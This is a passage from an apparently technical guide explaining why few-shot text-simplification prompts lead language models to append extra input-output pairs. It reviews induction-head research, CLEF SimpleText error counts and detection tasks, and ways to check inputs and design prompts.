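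Some heads match text more loosely. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even though the words differed. A head like this could help a model write another medical finding without repeating an old one, but the test only required the model to pick the right digit.

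In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for copying tokens and for copying the meaning of whole words. When they disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had the model repeat a sentence, it kept most of the meaning but dropped a phrase and reordered the rest. Disabling the meaning-copying heads instead made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at literal copying. In a further input-output pair, the field names must be copied literally, while a simplification must express the meaning of its source in different words, so the two may depend partly on different heads.

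In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ability to produce new answers depends on copying. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without scoring its predictions of tokens that an induction head could have supplied, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. On 34 tasks whose answers had to be generated, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When no demonstration had the same answer as the query, it did better than the normal model, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Accuracy was low in both models, but weak copying had not prevented the ability to produce new answers from developing.

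Models also differ in how readily they reuse a demonstration's content. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a small invented grammar, with one ending for "big", another for "many" and so on. Each prompt showed three of the four combinations and asked for the fourth on a new word. Six models strongly preferred an ending copied from the nearest example, eight preferred the correct new combination, and three were in between. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly. A model that tends to copy might repeat a demonstration after its answer where another model would invent a new pair, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

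### The start of another pair

These experiments used random tokens, repeated sentences or short answers, and for most of them it didn't matter what a model writes after its answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, counts either a line break or the end token as a stop. This is sensible when the answer is a single number, but a further pair also starts with a line break, so the measure can't distinguish stopping from starting another pair. A search found no experiment that tests whether a model begins another pair, so the link between induction heads and further pairs is an inference.

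The inference is stronger for "Original:" than for the blank line. "Original:" follows every blank line in the bridge prompt, but where a blank line could come next, the model might instead produce the end token or another continuation.

Researchers could separately measure the probability of a blank line after a finished answer and the probability of "Original" after the blank line. They could then give every demonstration different field names, or disable the induction heads, and see which probability fell. The results of disabling heads might be hard to interpret, though. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetitive output, but removing more made repetition increase again.

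## Recognising a further pair and measuring how often it occurs

Counting a model's further pairs requires only its outputs, not its token probabilities or attention heads. But models also add several other kinds of text after an answer, and most published counts combine these with further pairs.

### Classifying an output

The steps below apply to the raw output, before any script trims it.

1. Mark where the answer ends, which is the point at which the output has covered everything in the query. In the bridge example, this is after "found nothing wrong".
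2. Search the rest for the prompt's field names and close variants, such as "Source:" for "Original:". A field name with new text after it usually means a further pair. A "Simplified:" at the very start of the output is harmless, because the model has only repeated the last word of the prompt.
3. Look for a second source, with or without a field name. Compare it with the query and the demonstrations to see whether the model copied it or invented it. An invented source counts as a further pair even if the output breaks off before its simplification.
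4. Look for a second answer. If it rewrites the query again, it is only an alternative answer. If it rewrites a new source, it completes a further pair.
5. Compare the first answer with the demonstrations. A model can simplify a demonstration again and ignore the query, and the output then has no field name and nothing after the answer.
6. Sort whatever is left. It may be a sentence that could have come next in the source document, a comment on the task or a repetition.

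A program can do the second step well. In *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, Condrey (2026) used more than 40 search patterns, including "Input:", "Output:" and stock phrases such as "hope this helps". The fourth and sixth steps usually need a human reader, because a second answer and an added sentence can both look like ordinary simplified text.

### The taxonomy of Vendeville and colleagues

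Vendeville and colleagues sorted errors in simplified text into 14 types in four groups: fluency, alignment, information and simplification. Three types cover most of the additions the steps above would find.

Prompt misalignment is in the alignment group, which concerns the format of the answer. It covers outputs that add another question, source text or answer, whether or not it is related to the first, and outputs that add unneeded field names leading to one.

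Topic shift, in the information group, covers text related to the task or the prompt but not to the source document. In one example, the prompt demonstrates the task with a sentence about drones that learn to fly through city streets by imitating an expert pilot. The query is about research on autonomous vehicles, but the output simplifies the drone sentence instead.

Out-of-scope generation is in the simplification group. It covers opinions about the source, questions about it, translations of it and continuations of it.

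The table applies these types to made-up outputs for the bridge prompt.

| Output | Example | Type in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Further pair | "Original: Merovidine therapy reduced..." and its simplification | Prompt misalignment, topic shift |
| Second answer to the query | "Simplified: Sound waves showed cracks that inspectors had missed." | Prompt misalignment |
| Answer taken from a demonstration | "A year later, 14% of the people in the study still wet the bed." | Topic shift |
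| Added sentence | "Engineers closed the bridge for repairs." | Out-of-scope generation |
| Opinion | "This is worrying news for drivers." | Out-of-scope generation |

The types overlap, as the first row shows. The merovidine pair is another source and answer, but it also resembles the medical demonstrations and has nothing to do with bridges. Vendeville and colleagues' formal definitions would add a third label, out of scope. They treat a text as a set of facts, and a fact in the output is out of scope if it is not important for the simplification. Because they assume that every important fact is on the source's topic, any off-topic fact is also out of scope.

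### Hallucination or failure of format

Researchers disagree on whether added text of this kind is a hallucination. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*, write that people informally use the word for spurious information that a generative model introduces. A further pair fits that description. Ermakova and colleagues likewise called invented continuations of a source a form of hallucination. The best argument for this usage is that a reader who finds a drug claim in the summary of a paper about bridges is misled, whether the model got a fact wrong or continued for too long.

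The taxonomy supports the opposite view, although some of the same researchers worked on it. It has two types of hallucination, one for facts that contradict the source and one for facts that contradict general knowledge. Both apply only to facts on the source's topic. An invented heart-drug trial is off topic for a source about girder welds, so it fits neither type, even if it is false.

Other researchers also treat hallucination and extra output as separate problems. In *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText*, Largey, Wu and Mansouri (2025) report that many of their models produced "hallucinations and extraneous outputs" during fine-tuning. The full title of *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), a shared task on scientific publications, lists both hallucinations and "related observable overgeneration mistakes".

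A further pair can be called a failure of format because its cause and remedy differ from those of an error in content. If a model writes that seven welds had cracks instead of nine, it has simplified badly, and stopping it sooner would not help. But if it gives the right number and then adds a new pair, cutting the output after the answer removes the whole error. The extra text also need not be false, as with the summaries of real films on OpenAI's forum. However, "failure of format" understates the possible harm, because the term also covers errors as minor as a missing bracket.

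When counting errors, separating the different kinds matters more than what they are called. A single total for hallucinations would not show how many of them a stopping rule could remove.

### Counts from annotated simplifications

Vendeville and colleagues took their material from the 2024 round of SimpleText, an annual set of shared tasks at CLEF, a European evaluation conference. In these tasks, teams run their own systems on the same texts. Ten annotators made 2,659 annotations of simplified sentences.

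| Type | Annotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt misalignment | 96 | 3.61% |
| Topic shift | 152 | 5.72% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 418 | 15.72% |
| No error | 820 | 30.84% |

None of these is a count of further pairs. The 96 cases of prompt misalignment come closest, but they include second answers to the same query. The 152 topic shifts include general remarks about simplification and answers that rewrite a demonstration. Adding the two gives 248, or 9.3%, but this counts any output with both labels twice.

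The share among few-shot outputs alone could be higher or lower. Ermakova, Laimé and colleagues report in *Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 3* (2024) that the entries ranged from fine-tuned models to GPT-3.5 with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. A system with no demonstrations in its prompt has no pattern of pairs to continue, but its outputs still count towards the total.

Vendeville and colleagues had five annotators label the same 104 outputs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for the alignment group, the highest of the four groups, and 0.02 for the information group. All five annotators agreed about alignment on 76.8% of the outputs. This percentage is high relative to the kappa because alignment errors are uncommon, so annotators would often agree by chance that an output had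 none.

Given these results, the count of prompt misalignment is somewhat more reliable than the count of topic shifts. But the kappas are for whole groups, and the information group also includes contradictions of the source, which may account for much of the disagreement in that group. Annotators were also sometimes inconsistent in labelling outputs that appeared more than once in the set. Two of the five gave the same labels every time, but one did so only 56% of the time.

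Vendeville and colleagues also tested six existing tools on these errors, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve. By this measure, a random ranking scores about the same as the error's share of the data, which is about 0.04 for prompt misalignment and 0.06 for topic shift. FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether a text is consistent with its source, did best on both, scoring 0.12 and 0.15 respectively. The other five scored between 0.02 and 0.04 on prompt misalignment, no better than chance.

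The tools mostly check facts or compare wording, so their failure doesn't show that prompt misalignment is hard to detect. A further pair with its field names intact should be easy to find with a plain text search. In 2025, SimpleText teams could train detectors on 42,392 artificial examples of the taxonomy's errors and then test them on the human annotations. According to Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, the best F1 for the alignment group was 0.47, higher than for any other group of errors. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the detector flags.)

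### How common spurious sentences were in 2023 and 2024

The SimpleText organisers have also counted spurious sentences automatically. For the 2023 task, Ermakova and colleagues aligned each output with its source and flagged whole sentences that shared no tokens with it. In 24 of the 31 runs they list, flagged sentences amounted to 0–1% of the number of inputs. Four runs were above 20%. The highest was 55% (135 flagged sentences for 245 inputs), from a team that used BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model. Another team's BLOOMZ run had none, so the difference cannot be due to the model alone.

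These figures cover any sentence unrelated to its source, and the 135 are probably not further pairs. That run averaged one output sentence per source sentence, and its outputs were about two-thirds as long as the sources. If the flagged sentences had followed complete answers, the average would have been closer to 1.5, so most of them probably replaced the answer.

The rule can also miss a further pair. The invented "Original:" sentence about merovidine shares "the" and "of" with the bridge query, so the rule, read strictly, would not flag it. It would flag the sentence's simplification, which shares no words with the query. Ermakova and colleagues warn that the method can wrongly flag sentences when a system has substantially reordered the content.

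Spurious sentences were more widespread in 2024. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues report that 17 of 36 submissions had whole spurious sentences for at least 10% of their inputs, 14 for at least 20%, and 7 for at least 50%. These figures again include other spurious text as well as further pairs. In later runs, the same researchers found invented continuations of the source, comments by the model and text left over from faulty extraction. The change from 2023 is not a clear trend, because the teams, systems and test sentences were different.

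### Why the usual scores barely change

A team that looked only at its scores could miss these further pairs. The main score in SimpleText is SARI, which compares an output with both the source and human-written simplifications. It averages three scores, for the words and short phrases that the system kept, deleted and added.

An off-topic further pair has little effect on SARI's scores for kept and deleted words, since it shares few words with the source. It lowers the score for added words because its new words are not in the human versions. But that score is only a third of the total and is usually low already, as a system and a human writer seldom choose the same new words. If it is 9 out of 100, even reducing it to 0 would lower SARI by only 3 points.

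BLEU, a machine translation score, is more sensitive. It measures the share of the output's words and phrases that also occur in the human version, and penalises outputs that are too short. If every output doubled in length and none of the new text matched, BLEU would fall by about half. If only one output in ten doubled, a BLEU of 15 would fall to about 13.6. That drop would not stand out, because the eight runs with the highest SARI in 2024 had BLEU scores from 10.7 to 15.8.

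SARI is much less sensitive than BLEU to spurious sentences, although Ermakova and colleagues described both measures as almost completely insensitive to them. In an extreme case from 2024, one team's run with a small Phi model had outputs about 18 times as long as the sources on average. It still got a SARI of 36.8, compared with 43.6 for the best run and 12.0 for the unchanged source sentences, but its BLEU was 0.6, compared with 19.8 for the unchanged sentences. When the University of Amsterdam's team removed its added sentences in 2023, SARI rose by less than half a point and BLEU by two points.

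The extra text can even improve readability scores. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level depends only on sentence and word length, so short invented sentences make a text appear easier. The Phi run's grade level was 8.7, against 13.7 for the sources.

The ratio of output length to source length is a better warning sign, but only for individual outputs. If 4% of outputs double in length, the average ratio rises by just 0.04. In the BLOOMZ run with 135 flagged sentences, the average was 0.68, which looks like normal shortening.

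### The 2025 detection task

In 2025, SimpleText asked teams to detect spurious sentences in earlier systems' outputs, both with and without the source abstract. The best F1 was 0.99 with the source and 0.95 without it. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues concluded that detection is highly accurate even without the source, but noted that the mix of labels in the data may have helped.

The mix of labels accounts for nearly all of the result without the source. Of the 3,336 test sentences, 3,006 had the label "spurious", so a detector could do very well by giving every sentence that label:

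```
precision = 3,006 / 3,336 = 0.901
recall    = 1
F1        = 2 × 0.901 × 1 / (0.901 + 1) = 0.948
```

The method with the best F1, 0.953, did little more than this. Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025*, labelled every sentence spurious except for some one-word "sentences", most of which were lone full stops in the training data. They noted that the score depends mainly on performance on the larger class, so finding the grounded sentences hardly affects it.

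The area under the ROC curve depends less on the mix of labels. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random spurious sentence above a random grounded one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the source, detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.70. The run with the best F1 scored 0.55.

Detectors with access to the source did much better. Largey and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.99 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, which the mix of labels cannot explain. It is unclear what the system learned to detect, though, because the organisers had produced the labels with a simple rule. They aligned each sentence's tokens with the source and called the sentence spurious if more than 10% had no match.

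Good simplifications often fail that test. The answer in the bridge example begins "A test with sound waves found hidden cracks in nine of the bridge's welds." Only seven of its 14 words occur in the query, even counting "bridge's" as a match and ignoring word order. Half of the words are therefore unmatched, five times the permitted share, although the sentence contains no invented information. In a 20-word sentence, three plain synonyms would exceed the limit.

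The training data shows that the rule allows little rewriting. Collado-Montañez and colleagues found that, of the 1,399 training sentences without the "spurious" label, 790 were exact or nearly exact copies from the source and 244 were single full stops. These make up 74% of the supposedly grounded sentences. Treating near-copies and one-word sentences as grounded and everything else, apart from a few simple patterns, as spurious gave an F1 of 0.976 without a language model.

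The results with the source therefore mainly show that a program can distinguish copied text from rewritten text. Someone looking for further pairs has to distinguish them from good rewriting, but both have the same label in this data. Human annotators were far less strict than the automatic rule. They found no error in 31% of the simplifications that Vendeville and colleagues collected, while the rule left only about 10% of the sentences it was applied to unflagged. The two collections contain different sentences, but both come from SimpleText submissions.

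### The 2026 labels

The 2026 task replaced the single "spurious" label with five: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. Condrey reports that correct sentences were now the largest class. A further pair has no label of its own. Its field names might count as leaked instructions, its invented source as ungrounded injection and a copied demonstration as repetitive content, so the label counts won't give the number of further pairs either. The task is still called "Identify and avoid hallucination" on CLEF's *SimpleText* page for 2026, even though leaked instructions are a problem of format rather than hallucination.

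The best team scored 0.820 on document-level macro F1 for separating errors from correct text, and Condrey's team was second with 0.808. These scores are lower than those of 2025 but more informative, because macro F1 normally averages the scores for the two classes, so a detector that gave everything the same label could not exceed 0.5. The best accuracy for naming the type of error was 0.827.

Condrey's main system was a language model fine-tuned on 350,000 pairs of source text and output sentence. Its score fell from 0.922 on the development data to 0.808 on the test data, which is a reason to check any detector on new outputs before relying on it.

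Condrey also found that errors cluster towards the end of a document, and that once one sentence departs from the source, the next ones often do too. Further pairs would produce this pattern, since they come after the answer and each makes another more likely, but a model that continues the source or repeats itself would produce it too. Position can therefore help to find suspicious text, but can't show which kind of error it is.

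### Estimating a rate

No published figure covers further pairs alone, so users who need a rate for their own prompt have to measure it. The most useful number is the share of outputs with at least one further pair. The total number of pairs can mislead, because one output that runs to the length limit may contain dozens.

Small samples can easily miss the problem. If 3.6% of outputs contained a further pair, a sample of 50 would have none about 16% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent outputs contains a further pair, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 outputs and 0.3% for 1,000.

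For large collections, Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues suggest that a program could filter out the error-free outputs and people could classify a sample of the rest. Here, the program can search for field names, but people should also read a random sample of the outputs in which it finds none. Otherwise the count will miss any further pair that the model wrote without a field name.

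## Giving the model a complete input

The simplest precaution against invented text is to check that the model receives the whole input. An input can be incomplete in four ways: the query is empty, its sentence breaks off, the sentence comes without its document, or the prompt is too long and the software drops part of it. The table shows an example of each, using the bridge prompt and made-up outputs.

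| Problem | What the model receives | What it might write first |
|---|---|---|
| Empty query | "Original:" with nothing after it, then "Simplified:" | "People who took the new tablets slept about an hour longer." |
| Cut-off sentence | "...revealed subsurface fatigue cracks in nine girder" | "joints near the eastern support." |
| Missing document | The whole sentence, then "Simplified:" | A correct answer, then "The bridge will need repairs before winter." |
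| Overfull context window | A prompt without its beginning or its end | Depends on which part the software dropped |

In each case, the model fills a gap in the input with likely text. A complete input prevents this, but it doesn't remove the pattern that leads the model to write another pair after it finishes an answer.

### An empty query

A script can easily send an empty query, for example when it extracts no text from a scanned page. The template still adds its field names, so the model receives three demonstrations and a "Simplified:" with nothing to simplify. It will probably write a plain sentence like those in the demonstrations. This output would have no extra field name, so a text search for further pairs would miss it.

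If the prompt stops at "Original:" instead, the model writes the source as well. Two groups of researchers have deliberately used this to produce training data.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. Each prompt to GPT-3 listed eight numbered task instructions, usually six from this set and two that the model had produced earlier, and ended with "Task 9:". GPT-3 wrote the ninth task and could continue with more. Generation ended when the model stopped, reached the length limit or got to "Task 16", so one call could yield up to seven new tasks. In separate calls, GPT-3 wrote inputs and outputs for the new tasks. After removing near-duplicates and invalid text, the researchers had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, at a cost of about $600.

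The prompt that ended with "Task 9:" lists examples and leaves an empty slot at the end, much like a few-shot prompt with no query. One of the researchers checked 200 of the worked examples and found that the input suited the instruction in 79% of them, but the output was correct in only 58%. A model can therefore invent a plausible input and still give the wrong output for it.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) got instruction-tuned models to write inputs without any examples. Chat software puts one piece of fixed text before a user's message to open the user's turn, and another after it to close that turn and open the model's. The researchers sent Llama-3-Instruct only the opening piece. The likely next text was a user's message, so the model wrote one and finished it with an end token. They then sent this message to the model in the normal way to get a reply.

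The 8-billion-parameter version wrote 3 million requests in 1.55 hours on a server with four GPUs, and the 70-billion version wrote 1 million in 3.5 hours. Generating the replies took another 50 and 150 hours, respectively. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, while others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics.

Xu and colleagues could also steer the subject. For example, when they added an instruction describing the model as a mathematics assistant, it wrote mathematics questions. The medical demonstrations in the bridge prompt would probably also steer the output toward medicine when the query is empty. The researchers also note that few-shot prompts often produce new instructions that are too similar to the examples, which is a drawback when collecting varied data.

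Unlike in *Magpie*, when an ordinary chat call contains an empty message, the software closes the user's turn and opens the model's, so the model has to reply to the message instead of writing the user's message itself. *Magpie* therefore shows that instruction-tuned models can still invent inputs, but not how often they do so when a user accidentally sends an empty message.

Tests with missing images are a closer parallel to that accident. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text described images they had not received. The descriptions in their reasoning were not noticeably different from those they wrote with a real image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes such answers as confident and often correct. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, so a correct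 answer is weak evidence that the input arrived.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* hypothesises that training data never include a question with its image missing, so a model fills in a likely image from the question. The imagined image also tends to show something noteworthy, since people mostly collect noteworthy images. A few-shot simplification prompt has a similar limitation, because every demonstration includes a source, so none shows what to do without one. Published abstracts also favour noteworthy results, so the findings a model invents for an empty query may be more striking than usual, although this is only a guess.

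Before calling the model, the program should check the source and skip the call if it is empty, contains only spaces and line breaks, or is a placeholder such as "N/A". It should also check the filled template, because a misspelled variable name can leave the slot empty even when the source exists. These checks can be strict for simplification, which always needs a source. Some other tasks need only an instruction, as in 35,878 of the examples that Wang and colleagues collected, which had no input.

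### A cut-off sentence

The effect of a cut depends on whether it happens before or after the script fills the template. If the software cuts the finished prompt after "cracks in nine girder", the last "Simplified:" is lost too, so the model will probably complete the sentence first. It might add "joints near the eastern support", write "Simplified:" itself and then simplify the whole sentence. The real paper found the cracks in welds and may not mention an eastern support. A script that keeps only the text after "Simplified:" would discard the invented ending, which is the clearest sign of the problem.

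If the cut happens earlier, the template still puts "Simplified:" after the fragment. The model then can't complete the source first, but it may fill the gap in its answer. "Cracks in nine girder" could easily become "cracks in nine of the bridge's girders", even though the nine welds might all be on one girder. The answer would also omit an important part of the finding, that the welds had passed visual inspection. This error is harder to notice because the output is a single, fluent sentence in the right format.

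Text can be cut mid-sentence by a database field with a maximum length, a line break in a PDF or a program that mistakes the full stop in an abbreviation for the end of a sentence. In the 2025 SimpleText data, each entry in the file of system outputs is treated as a sentence, but one is only the fragment "system and present our results."

Before calling the model, it helps to check that the source ends with closing punctuation and that the prompt ends with the last field name. Punctuation alone isn't enough, since a cut can fall just after "approx." and a complete heading may have no full stop. Comparing the source with the original document is safer. If many sources have the same length, such as 255 characters, a length limit has probably cut them.

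### A sentence without its document

A grammatically complete sentence can still lack context. The bridge query mentions "the bridge" without identifying it, so an earlier sentence in the paper presumably does. The paper probably also continues after the query sentence, but the prompt includes neither the earlier text nor the later text.

Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues explain how this can lead to spurious content. A model given one long sentence from an abstract may need several short sentences to simplify it, so a longer output isn't necessarily wrong. But once the model has covered the source, it may continue the text, and without the rest of the abstract, it writes the sentences most likely to follow. In the bridge example, a sentence about repairs before winter would be coherent and might be true, but the source doesn't support it.

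If a script simplifies a document one sentence at a time, the model can add an invented sentence after each one. The 2025 SimpleText test set had 9,160 sentences from 666 documents, or about 14 per document. If each call had an independent 2% chance of adding a sentence, about a quarter of documents of that length would have at least one addition. When the prompt contains the whole document, the model can follow each sentence with the real next one, so invented continuations should be more likely at the end of the document than between sentences.

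In the 2023 SimpleText task, one system made the kind of mistake that context could prevent. Ermakova and colleagues list a source sentence about what users can do with the AEGIS App, which helps people manage wildfires. The system's output was that the app is available on the Google Play store, which distributes Android apps. Another source sentence, apparently from the same abstract, describes the app as running on Windows Phone, which a model that received only the first sentence could not have known. Because the invented statement replaced the simplification, this is an example of guessing without context, not of continuing past the answer.

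An experiment on image descriptions offers a loose analogy. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models on 500 photographs, cropping each to a central square with about a third of its original area. Objects that were not in the picture appeared earlier in the descriptions of cropped photographs than in those of full ones. The researchers suggest that this happened because the models had fewer real objects to describe. Similarly, a model that has simplified its only sentence has no source text left to work from.

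Invented objects again appeared earlier when Zheng and colleagues left the image whole but added two accurate sentences about it to the prompt and asked for other details. Adding more sentences moved them earlier still. The prompt had already covered some of the real objects, so the models had fewer left to mention. These tests measured where invented objects appeared, not how many there were, and describing a photograph is a much more open task than simplifying a sentence, so they can't show how much the missing document matters in simplification.

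Before calling the model, the program should store each sentence with its document and position, and confirm that the document is available. It should also check the sentence for phrases that depend on earlier text, such as "this method", "these results" or "the bridge". If there are any, the prompt should include the text they refer to, clearly separated from the sentence that the model should simplify.

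### A prompt longer than the context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, and it normally has to hold both the prompt and the output. Some services reject a prompt that is too long, which makes the problem obvious. Other software drops tokens to make the prompt fit, sometimes without warning.

If the software drops the beginning of the bridge prompt, the prompt loses its instruction and perhaps part of a demonstration. It might then start with "relative to controls." and continue with the third simplification and the query. The model can still simplify the query, but it has fewer examples and no instruction to keep the meaning.

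Dropping the end of the prompt is worse because the end contains the query. A cut inside the query leaves an unfinished sentence. A cut just after the third demonstration removes the whole query, so the model will probably write a new "Original:" next, much as the model in *Self-Instruct* wrote a new task. The source sentence may be complete in the user's file even though the model did not receive all of it.

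The bridge prompt has about 200 tokens, but prompts that contain whole documents can be much longer. If each abstract and each simplification has about 500 tokens, three demonstrations and a query take about 3,500 tokens, and the answer needs another 500. The total of about 4,000 tokens is nearly twice the 2,048-token window of the original GPT-3. Most current models have far larger windows, but software that runs models on a user's own computer may set a lower limit by default.

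Before calling the model, you can check that the prompt will fit by filling the template and counting its tokens with the model's own tokenizer, including any that the chat format adds. This count plus the maximum output length should not exceed the limit set in the software, which may be lower than the model's own limit. If the total is too high, you can remove a whole demonstration or divide the source at a sentence boundary. A trial call then lets you compare your prompt count with the number of prompt tokens that the service reports. A lower reported number may mean that the software dropped some text.

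### Further pairs after a complete query

A complete query gives the model real input to base its first answer on, so the model should invent that answer much less often. But the pattern of pairs is still in the context afterwards, so a complete query should do much less to prevent further pairs.

The film prompt on OpenAI's forum had a complete query, and so did an example in Wang and colleagues' evaluation. In that example, the instruction was to complete a well-known saying, and the input was "two things are infinite". One model, which the evaluation sheet doesn't name, answered "the universe and human stupidity", then wrote "Input:" with a different saying and kept repeating that line. This output got a C on the researchers' four-level scale, while the same answer without the extra lines got a B. Their description of a C includes cases where GPT-3 gives a valid output and then continues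 with irrelevant text.

The same researchers tested the original GPT-3 on 119 tasks with 100 inputs each, using a description of the task but no demonstrations. The model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at a sensible point. After they fine-tuned it on its own generated examples, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The test inputs were no more complete than before, so the improvement came from training. However, it reflects both better answers and better stopping, which the score doesn't separate.

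*Magpie* also generates longer conversations. After a complete request and reply, Xu and colleagues opened another user turn, and the model wrote a follow-up request. The smaller model sometimes didn't stay in the user's role, so they added an instruction restating that role. A finished exchange therefore doesn't prevent an instruction-tuned model from writing another input. In normal use, though, the software waits for the real user instead of opening the next turn itself.

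Giving the model a whole document doesn't guarantee that it will stop after its answer either. In two document-level runs at SimpleText 2025, more than three-quarters of the outputs had extra text at the end. Like the earlier SimpleText counts, this count includes other extra text as well as further input-output pairs.

A search found no controlled test of input completeness in few-shot simplification. The study by Kew and colleagues comes close, because its few-shot prompts had a complete sentence or short text as the query. They checked 300 outputs by hand and found hallucinations in 12.33%, none of them from the closed-weight models (those available only through a company's service). But they compared prompt wordings and layouts, not complete and incomplete inputs, and did not count further input-output pairs separately. They also gave the queries without the surrounding documents, so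 we can't tell from their results whether more context would have helped.

A direct test would use the same model, settings and demonstrations with several versions of each query: empty, cut off, complete, and complete with the abstract added. Researchers would count invented first answers, continuations of the source and further pairs separately. If the explanation above is right, the complete versions should have far fewer invented first answers but nearly as many further pairs. Further pairs may be uncommon, so the test would need a large sample. Researchers would need about 1,100 outputs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

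## Writing the instruction and the examples

A few-shot prompt contains a pattern of input-output pairs even when its query is complete. The user can remove the pattern by leaving out the demonstrations, or keep them and add a marker after each answer so that software can detect where it ends. The best version of the bridge prompt therefore depends on whether the model needs demonstrations.

### Whether to use demonstrations

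A prompt without demonstrations gives the model no pairs to continue. An instruction-tuned model can usually simplify a sentence from an instruction alone, so this is the best prompt to try first. A base model usually needs demonstrations to show it the task.

*Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of prompt on nine small models. One prompt was a plain instruction to make the sentence easy to understand and keep its meaning. Another had a short instruction and three demonstrations with the field names "Complex:" and "Simple:". A third had no demonstrations and asked for common words suitable for an intermediate learner of English. The table shows results for three of the models on Wikipedia sentences. BERTScore measures how close an output's meaning is to that of human-written simplifications.

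| Model | Prompt | Copied unchanged | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | Plain instruction | 75% | 24.7 | 90.2 |
| | Three demonstrations | 31% | 31.3 | 87.7 |
| | Instruction naming the reader | 31% | 33.4 | 88.7 |
| Flan-T5-large | Plain instruction | 40% | 29.5 | 89.4 |
| | Three demonstrations | 32% | 32.6 | 89.0 |
| | Instruction naming the reader | 22% | 36.3 | 86.8 |
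| BART-base | Plain instruction | 90% | 22.6 | 90.2 |
| | Three demonstrations | 0% | 26.7 | −6.9 |
| | Instruction naming the reader | 73% | 26.2 | 87.5 |

The two instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models often returned the sentence unchanged after the plain instruction, and demonstrations made them rewrite more. But they got a higher SARI with the instruction that named the reader than with demonstrations, both here and on medical texts. A more specific instruction may therefore be an effective substitute for demonstrations, and it gives the model no pairs to continue.

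BART-base, which is not instruction-tuned, did much worse with demonstrations. Its BERTScore with the plain instruction was high only because the model copied most of the sentences. With demonstrations, it stopped copying, but its output had almost nothing in common with the human versions. For six of the nine models, BERTScore was more than 25 points lower with demonstrations than with the plain instruction. Cohen and colleagues warn that a model that never copies its input may be repeating parts of the prompt or writing unrelated text.

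This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because the instructions also differed in wording. All nine models have fewer than a billion parameters and are encoder-decoders, in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the output as a separate text instead of directly continuing the prompt. The study also didn't count further input-output pairs.

For an instruction-tuned model, the bridge prompt can become much shorter:

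```
Rewrite the sentence below in plain English for adults with no technical
training. Use common words and keep every fact and number. Write only
the simplified text.
```

Ultrasonic testing of the bridge revealed subsurface fatigue cracks in nine girder welds that had passed visual inspection.
```

The new instruction names the readers and includes a request to keep numbers, because the query gives a number of welds. The prompt no longer needs field names because it has only one sentence to identify.

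### How many demonstrations

If the style of the answers is wrong, or the model is a base model, the user can put demonstrations back. Using fewer weakens the pattern only slightly. In the earlier toy calculation, going from three to two lowers the chance that the model writes a further pair from 0.80 to 0.75. It matters more that each demonstration shows something the model would otherwise get wrong.

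The physiotherapy demonstration should be removed from the bridge prompt. It rounds "a mean of 1.8 days" to "about two days", which may be fine for that sentence but conflicts with the new instruction to keep every number. The bedwetting demonstration keeps its 14%, and the blood sugar one shows how to explain a technical term, so both can stay.

Engineering demonstrations might suit the query better, but any source text the model invented would then probably be about engineering too, which would make it harder to notice. This is a reason to keep the medical demonstrations as long as the model simplifies engineering text well enough with them.

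### How to lay out and separate the pairs

The study by Kew and colleagues is useful evidence on layout, although its 44 models, which ranged from 60 million to 176 billion parameters, date from 2023 or earlier. Models preserved meaning slightly better when the prompt used field names rather than running sentences. One of the two formats with field names had a longer instruction that described ways to simplify, but the other had the same instruction as the format with running sentences, so the advantage doesn't depend on the wording of the instruction.

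Fixed field names show the model exactly where the source ends and the answer begins, but they also show it how to start another pair, which it can do instead of stopping. Running sentences don't solve this, because every example in that format began with "The sentence" and introduced the answer with the same phrase. A user who needs demonstrations may as well use field names, which are clearer, and handle stopping separately.

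Kew and colleagues limited each output to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words of ordinary English, and describe no stop sequence or trimming. In their medical test set, the human simplifications average 27 words and the sources 26, so a model could finish its answer, write a whole new source and start simplifying it before reaching the limit.

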